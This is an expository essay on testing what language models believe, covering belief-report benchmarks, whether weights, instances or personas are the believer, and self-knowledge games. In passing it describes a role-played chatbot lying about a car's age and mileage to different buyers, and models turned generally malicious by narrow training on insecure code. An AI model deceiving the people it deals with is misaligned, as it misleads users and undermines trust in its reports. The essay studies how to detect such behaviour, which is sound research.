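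The models also behaved differently. Those trained on the reactions of people who felt worthless were 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points less likely, depending on the model, to state a need of their own than those trained on the opposite belief. The training data attributed the belief to one character, but its effects extended beyond that character.

These results suggest that models can learn to discount a claim when the training data gives them a reason to, as with the less reliable news source. When the data is written in the first person and the model has nothing to contrast it with, the belief may become part of the model's general behavior.

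### Which models the results describe

The models in the expanded KaBLE study date from early 2025 or before. The studies of user beliefs and of "thinks" tested only open-weight models, many of them small. Even Claude Haiku 5.5 is smaller than Anthropic's best models. These results therefore don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may well have no difficulty confirming that a user holds a false belief.

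The experiments still show what can go wrong, and so what a test of newer models should check. The gap for third-person beliefs nearly vanished between older and newer models while the gap for the user's beliefs hardly changed, so success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. None of the experiments asked a model about its own belief in the same claims.

### A test that crosses the questions

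A better test would vary the form of the question and the person it concerns separately:

| | First person (the model) | Third person (Mary) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Is it true that p?" | "Is it true that p?", after a story about Mary's view of p |
| Embedded question | "Do you believe that p?" | "Does Mary believe that p?", after the same story |

To avoid the weaknesses of earlier experiments, a tester could proceed as follows:

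1. Ask the model many bare questions in several wordings, and keep claims that it steadily accepts and claims that it steadily rejects. Include some that it gets wrong.
2. Write a story for each claim in which Mary believes it, rejects it or has never thought about it, so that "yes" is not always the right answer about her.
3. Put the four questions to the model in separate conversations, with "I have no view" as a possible answer about the model and "she has no view" as one about Mary.
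4. Repeat the questions with "think" and "am certain" in place of "believe", and with a second name for someone in the claim that Mary does not know.

The tester can then measure how far the model's own view leaks into its answers about Mary:

leak = Pr("yes" | Mary believes p, the model accepts p) − Pr("yes" | Mary believes p, the model rejects p).

If the answers depend only on Mary's view, the leak is zero. A negative leak would suggest that the model treats "believes" as a hint that Mary is wrong. In KaBLE's task about the user, the corresponding figure for GPT-4o was 0.982 − 0.644, or about 0.34, using the truth of p in place of the model's view. Mary's view may also affect the bare answers in the third-person column, which would not be a mistake if the model was unsure about p and had reason to trust her.

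The four views make different use of the results. The logic of belief reports determines which answers about Mary are correct, but it can't be used to predict how a model will answer. Someone who accepts that logic blocks the inference from answers to beliefs would have to dismiss even a perfect match between a model's answers to "Is it true that p?" and "Do you believe that p?" It would be strange to dismiss a match that included claims the model gets wrong, since the truth of the claims could not explain it.

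If the disquotation principle and Evans's observation are right, a sincere, competent model with beliefs will say "yes" to both first-person questions or to neither. Matching answers would prove little on their own, because a model that confused the two questions would also give them. They would mean more if the same model answered correctly about Mary's belief when she disagreed with the model, because it would at least have shown that it can distinguish whether someone believes a claim from whether the claim is true.

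Interpretationists would also want to test the model's choices, such as bets on p. They predict that a single degree of belief will explain both the model's bare answers and its bets, and that the model will predict Mary's bets from her beliefs rather than its own. Representationalists predict that some internal state underlies both the bare answer and the self-report, so altering that state should change both but not the answer about Mary.

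The views would disagree most about a model that says p is true, denies believing it, and accepts every favourable bet on it. Someone who relies on disquotation would have to find out whether the statement or the denial was insincere, careless or confused. An interpretationist would conclude that the model believes p and treat the denial as an isolated answer that doesn't fit the rest of its behaviour. A representationalist would ask whether the internal state that causes the model's statement also causes its bets.

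## Whose belief an answer reports: the model's, a character's or another system's

Mary tells a chatbot that her flight leaves at six, then asks, "Do you believe that my flight leaves at six?" It answers "yes". Meanwhile, the same model is running in thousands of other conversations where nobody has mentioned Mary. The answer seems wrong if "you" refers to the model in general, but it may be right if "you" refers only to the model in this conversation. A report of the form "X believes that p" can't be checked until it is clear what X is.

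### Weights, instances and threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that chatbot users are talking to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". He uses the prefix to set aside whether these are real beliefs. That leaves the question of what has them, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, go through his candidates.

One candidate for the believer is the model itself, meaning its design and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chalmers objects that the weights do not change during a conversation, so nothing about Mary's flight is added to them. The same weights also produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits all of it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one machine may compute the first reply in New York and another the next in Texas, and each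 handles many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the instance, meaning the weights together with one conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of the instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on machines around the world. But a company may switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants the quasi-agent to survive the switch, so he identifies it with a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

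Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them in later predictions. Some of these results never appear in the transcript. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", its activations already represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would lack this stored plan and might end the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin infer that a change of model introduces a new mind.

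The candidates give different verdicts on what Mary's chatbot believes:

| Believer | Paris is the capital of France | Mary's flight leaves at six |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if weights can believe anything | No |
| The instance talking to Mary | Yes | Yes |
| An instance talking to someone else | Yes | No |
| The thread, after a switch of model | Yes | Yes, if the new model accepts what the transcript says |

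Whose belief a tester has in mind rarely matters for general knowledge, but it matters a good deal for anything the model has learned or worked out in the conversation.

### Characters and roles

A model can also speak as someone else, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that it always does. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. On their account, the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person as of 2018, who would believe this, but the model itself does not literally believe it.

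"Role play with large language models" compares the model's role to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and keeps to it. The paper argues that a chatbot instead just keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. In that case, the chatbot had no particular object in mind when it said "I'm thinking of an object." The rabbit example shows that models do sometimes settle on a word before writing it, so a tester has to check whether a model has settled on an answer.

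A tester can also sort false answers by generating a reply many times, without first deciding who the believer is. According to Shanahan and his co-authors, the replies will vary widely if the model is making something up, and will stay much the same if it has absorbed a mistake from its training. A model that plays a deceiver may also be consistent, but its story should change with its audience. In their example, a chatbot selling a car has to lie about the car's age to a buyer who doesn't know it, and about the mileage to another buyer who doesn't know that, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the deception.

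Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not yet been trained to be assistants, and they said it was unclear how well their account would apply after that training. Developers use the training to try to produce one stable character. Beckmann and Butlin call a character a persona if it is stable, is recognisable across conversations, and has broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the clearest case. Another, which Chalmers named "Aura", can appear when a user keeps asking a model about its own experience until it claims to be conscious.

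Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the character Aura. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations the model had stored for its own earlier words slightly towards the assistant. They then asked "Who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. This is a preliminary experiment on one model, but it shows that the same weights and the same transcript can yield conflicting self-reports.

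They therefore add two candidates. The believer could be one persona within one conversation, in which case Mary would be talking to someone new once the assistant became Aura. But Aura would still have access to everything the assistant had learned, including the time of the flight. People whose character changes after a brain injury also keep their memories, and others usually regard them as the same person.

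Alternatively, the believer could be whatever produces a given persona in every conversation. On this view, if one user convinces Aura that p and another convinces it that not-p, a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many branches, and that conflicting beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person's conflicting beliefs at different times. Even so, a report of such a belief would have to name the conversation, much as a report of a view someone has given up has to say when they held it.

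Some roles change a model's internal representations of truth more than others. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal direction that separates true claims from false ones changed with the persona. They also report that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found much less change when models played historical figures. A model could play Charles Darwin convincingly while its representations of truth stayed largely intact. These representations changed more in models that had become generally malicious after researchers trained them on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

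If the persona is only a role the model plays, an answer in the voice of Darwin reports what Darwin would have thought, and a tester can still look for the model's own view by asking it outside the role or by using a probe. If the persona goes deeper than that, the model may have no separate view to find.

### Whether there is a believer at all

Some philosophers and scientists think none of these candidates believes anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model's "yes" does not mean yes, and the disquotation principle cannot apply, because the model has not accepted any claim. The model's plan to end a line with "rabbit" looks something like an intention, but not an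 intention to mean something by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument does not rule out other evidence of belief. Many people think a dog believes its owner is at the door, for example, although the dog has no intentions about the meanings of words.

Another argument concerns contact with the world. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a highly intelligent octopus listens in on two stranded people, learns to predict their messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It does well until a good reply depends on things it has never been able to observe. Goldstein and Levinstein call this kind of worry "symbol grounding" and argue that it fails.

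Some evidence supports their view. Freire and colleagues describe a small model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although it had never been shown a board, the model developed an internal representation that kept track of one, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. Freire and colleagues still don't regard such findings as proof of knowledge or understanding in the human sense.

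Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite extreme, that today's chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from everyday descriptions, such as "ChatGPT answers questions", and argue that whatever answers questions knows things, and whatever knows things has beliefs. A sceptic will resist the first step, since a railway timetable also supplies answers without knowing anything. Cappelen and Dever point out that people soon stopped seeing a mind in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but still see one in current models after long conversations. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

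Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They examine two common arguments that models have no minds. The first is that a model that really understood something should handle every task that calls for that understanding, but models fail at some that look easy. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given that answer even when the user changed the story so that the mother was the one who died.

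But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. We don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs about Noah. A mistake counts against someone having a belief only if lacking that belief would explain the mistake better than haste or a misleading question would.

The second argument is that training to predict the next word already explains everything a model writes, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one that leaves out beliefs is better. A description of Mary's brain cells does not compete with the explanation that she took an umbrella because she believed it was raining. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is"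 may likewise involve reasoning. The appeal to prediction is also uninformative because it would fit anything the model wrote.

They conclude that people may reasonably attribute beliefs to models in an undemanding sense, such as the representationalist one. Researchers would then need experiments to determine whether a given model has the right kind of internal state.

They accept that the second argument is stronger against reports of conscious experience, because models have read many descriptions of experience and could reproduce them without having any. Models seem equally able to reproduce "I believe that p" without having beliefs, since the phrase is just as common in the training text. A model's statement that it has beliefs is therefore weak evidence that it does, even if its answers about Paris are good evidence of some state that represents Paris as the capital of France.

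### How much depends on the instance

Smolin and Wilder, who inferred latent beliefs from many answers, also measured how far instances of one model agree. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each of their three domains:

1. They had the model reason about a case five separate times, for example about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without telling it to settle on a number.
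2. They continued each of the five stretches of reasoning several times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case.
3. They compared answers that followed the same reasoning with answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

Answers after the same reasoning were closer together. To measure by how much, let V₁ be the variance between the five stretches of reasoning and V₂ the variance among answers that follow the same one. The share of the variation that depends on the reasoning is

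V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

This was typically about 0.5. It would be 0.5 if, for instance, the average answer varied between stretches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after the same stretch also had a standard deviation of 10 points.

The instances also had something in common. Smolin and Wilder asked the model all 16 of their questions after each stretch of reasoning, and used some of the answers to predict the others. Predictions based on answers from a different stretch of reasoning about the same case were still better than guessing, but answers from the same stretch usually gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin.

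So "the model believes that this patient probably has kidney disease" is best understood as a claim about what its instances tend to conclude. One answer shows what one instance concluded, plus some noise. A tester who wants the general tendency should restart the reasoning for each answer. With the figures in the example, the average of five answers after a single stretch of reasoning has a variance of 100 + 100/5 = 120, or a typical error of about 11 points. The average of five answers from separate stretches of reasoning has a variance of (100 + 100)/5 = 40, or a typical error of about 6 points.

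Some of the agreement within a stretch may arise simply because the reasoning already states a conclusion. If it ends with "this player is almost certainly the werewolf", any competent reader, including a different model, would then give a high probability. One could test this by giving one model's reasoning to another. The cases were also uncertain, which left plenty of room for instances to disagree. They would presumably differ much less about the capital of France.

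### "You" and the model's own name

Replacing one term for the believer with another doesn't change whether a belief report is true, so "Do you believe that p?" and "Does Gemini believe that p?" have the same correct answer if "you" and "Gemini" refer to the same thing.

"You" and the product name may not refer to the same thing. In the conversation with Mary, "you" most naturally refers to the instance, while "Gemini" may refer to the weights or to the character that the company trained. The instance could correctly say both that it believes Mary's flight leaves at six and that Gemini, in general, has no view. When Shanahan and colleagues asked ChatGPT about this in 2023, it replied that its "I" could mean either the specific instance or ChatGPT as a whole.

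Even if the two expressions refer to the same thing, a model may not know it. The American philosopher John Perry described in 1979 how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry himself was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

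In the same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. On Hintikka's account, a believer's state is a set of possible worlds, and for each god that set contains only the actual world, w. Nothing is left for him to learn, yet he is still missing something. Lewis's solution was to use pairs, each made up of a world and someone in it whom the believer might be. Each god's state is then

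{(w, the god of manna), (w, the god of thunderbolts)},

and when he finds out who he is, he removes one of the pairs.

A model could be in the same position if it had read everything about Gemini and everything about Qwen but could not tell which of them it was. It would then answer "Does Gemini believe that p?" from what it had read about Gemini, and "Do you believe that p?" from its own view of p. In an experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini went along with this, which suggests that such confusion is easy to produce.

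This is consistent with the rule that one name for the believer can replace another. "Gemini believes that p" keeps its truth value whichever name we use for Gemini. But the model's answer expresses the model's own belief about Gemini, which we report as "The model believes that Gemini believes that p". There, "Gemini" comes after the first "that", where swapping names can change the truth value.

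If a model answers differently when a question says "you" than when it uses the model's name, a tester should ask whether it is the model with that name and what it takes "you" to refer to. If it denies being that model, the difference probably comes from a mistake about who it is. If it knows its name and takes "you" to refer to the same model, the difference needs another explanation, such as training that makes it disclaim beliefs only when someone says "you".

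### Knowing what one does not know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared how well models track their own knowledge and someone else's. The models played a text game in which two teams of two watch objects go in and out of containers in a room. Players sometimes leave and cannot see what happens while they are outside. At the end, one player is chosen to say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that answer, the model can ask someone what is in the container or tell someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing anything.

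In the self-knowledge task, the model has to answer. If it was in the room throughout, it should pass. If it left while others stayed, Ackerman counts asking its teammate as correct, since somebody may have moved the object. In the other two tasks, the teammate has to answer, and the model should tell the teammate what is in the container only if the teammate is wrong about it.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. The results below are for models that had to respond without reasoning first. In the tasks that called for an action, a model that did the same thing every time would score 50 per cent.

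| Models and kind of response | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | Teammate's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven more capable models, choosing an action | 53.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| The same seven, with a list of what each player knows or believes | 91.9% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Six of the seven, answering questions in words | 61.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| The seven weakest models, choosing an action | 39.3% | 44.0% | 42.9% |
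| The weakest models, answering questions in words | 73.8% | 86.4% | 78.6% |

Some of these averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3 per cent when it had to act on whether its teammate's belief was true or false, while the other six capable models scored between 53 and 63. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both older than GPT-5, scored 90 and 77 per cent on the teammate's knowledge, although Ackerman writes that such models failed every task when they could not reason first. When models could reason before acting, the best came close to a perfect score on all the tasks, including the one about themselves.

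When the model has to choose an action, the result for self-knowledge is weaker than it looks. Suppose a player has left the room and thinks there is a probability q that the apple is still in the box. Passing earns q points on average, and asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Asking is therefore better only if q is below one half. A player who thinks the apple is probably still in the box would be right to pass, but Ackerman counts passing as an error.

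The questions in words do not have this problem. The model had to say whether it knew "for certain" what the container held, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right only 52.5 per cent of the time. But this comparison is not quite fair either, because the text described the move that an ignorant teammate had missed, whereas it described nothing after an ignorant model left the room. The model had to consider that something might have happened unseen. A better comparison would include a teammate who leaves the room and a text that describes nothing afterwards.

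GPT-4o Mini, one of the weak models, made a mistake that a test of belief reports should look for: it said what was true when asked what someone else believed. When Ackerman asked it what its teammate believed was in a container, and the teammate was wrong, it answered correctly only 16 per cent of the time. Every wrong answer named the object that was really there, so the model was answering the simpler question of what was in the container.

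The models' written reasoning also resembles Perry's supermarket case. Models that called the player "you" in their reasoning tended to do worse on the self-knowledge task than those that wrote "I", although models that used "I" very often also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer. A model that writes "you" may be treating the player as somebody else, though the correlation does not prove this. In any case, the player is a character in a game, so a model could lose track of what that character has seen and still report accurately whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France.

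### Asking one system about another

In Ackerman's game, the prompt contained everything the model needed to work out what its teammate believed. Someone who asks one chatbot what another believes is usually worse off. Suppose a tester asks system A, "Does system B believe that p?", and A answers "yes". Two steps lead from this answer to B's belief:

1. A says that B believes p, so A believes that B believes p.
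2. A believes that B believes p, so B believes p.

The first step depends on whether A is sincere and has understood the question, and the second on how reliable A is about B. Some invented figures can illustrate how much information is lost over the two steps. Before A answers, the tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B believes p. If B believes p, A thinks that it does 80 per cent of the time. If B does not, A still thinks that it does 40 per cent of the time. A says "yes" 95 per cent of the time when it thinks that B believes p, and 10 per cent of the time when it does not.

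The probability that A thinks B believes p is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so A says "yes" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. After a "yes", the probabilities are:

- that A believes that B believes p: 0.57 / 0.61, or about 93 per cent;
- that B believes p: (0.5 × 0.78) / 0.61, or about 64 per cent.

The 0.78 is the probability that A says "yes" if B does believe p, which is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1. In this example, the answer is strong evidence about A and only slight evidence about B. If A were right about B 95 per cent of the time, whether or not B believes p, the second figure would rise to about 86 per cent.

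A tester can easily overestimate how reliably A reports B's beliefs. Suppose A knows nothing about B and answers with its own view of p. If A and B agree about 90 per cent of claims, A's answers about B will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the tester might conclude that A understands B well. But A would be wrong about every claim on which they differ. The risk of overestimating A is greatest when B is another instance of the same model, because the two will agree about most things even if neither has any insight into the other.

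A tester should therefore score A only on claims where A and B disagree, using B's own answers and choices as the best available guide to what B believes. If A can predict which of those claims B will accept, it has some information about B. Otherwise, its answer to "Does B believe that p?" mostly reflects A's own view of p.
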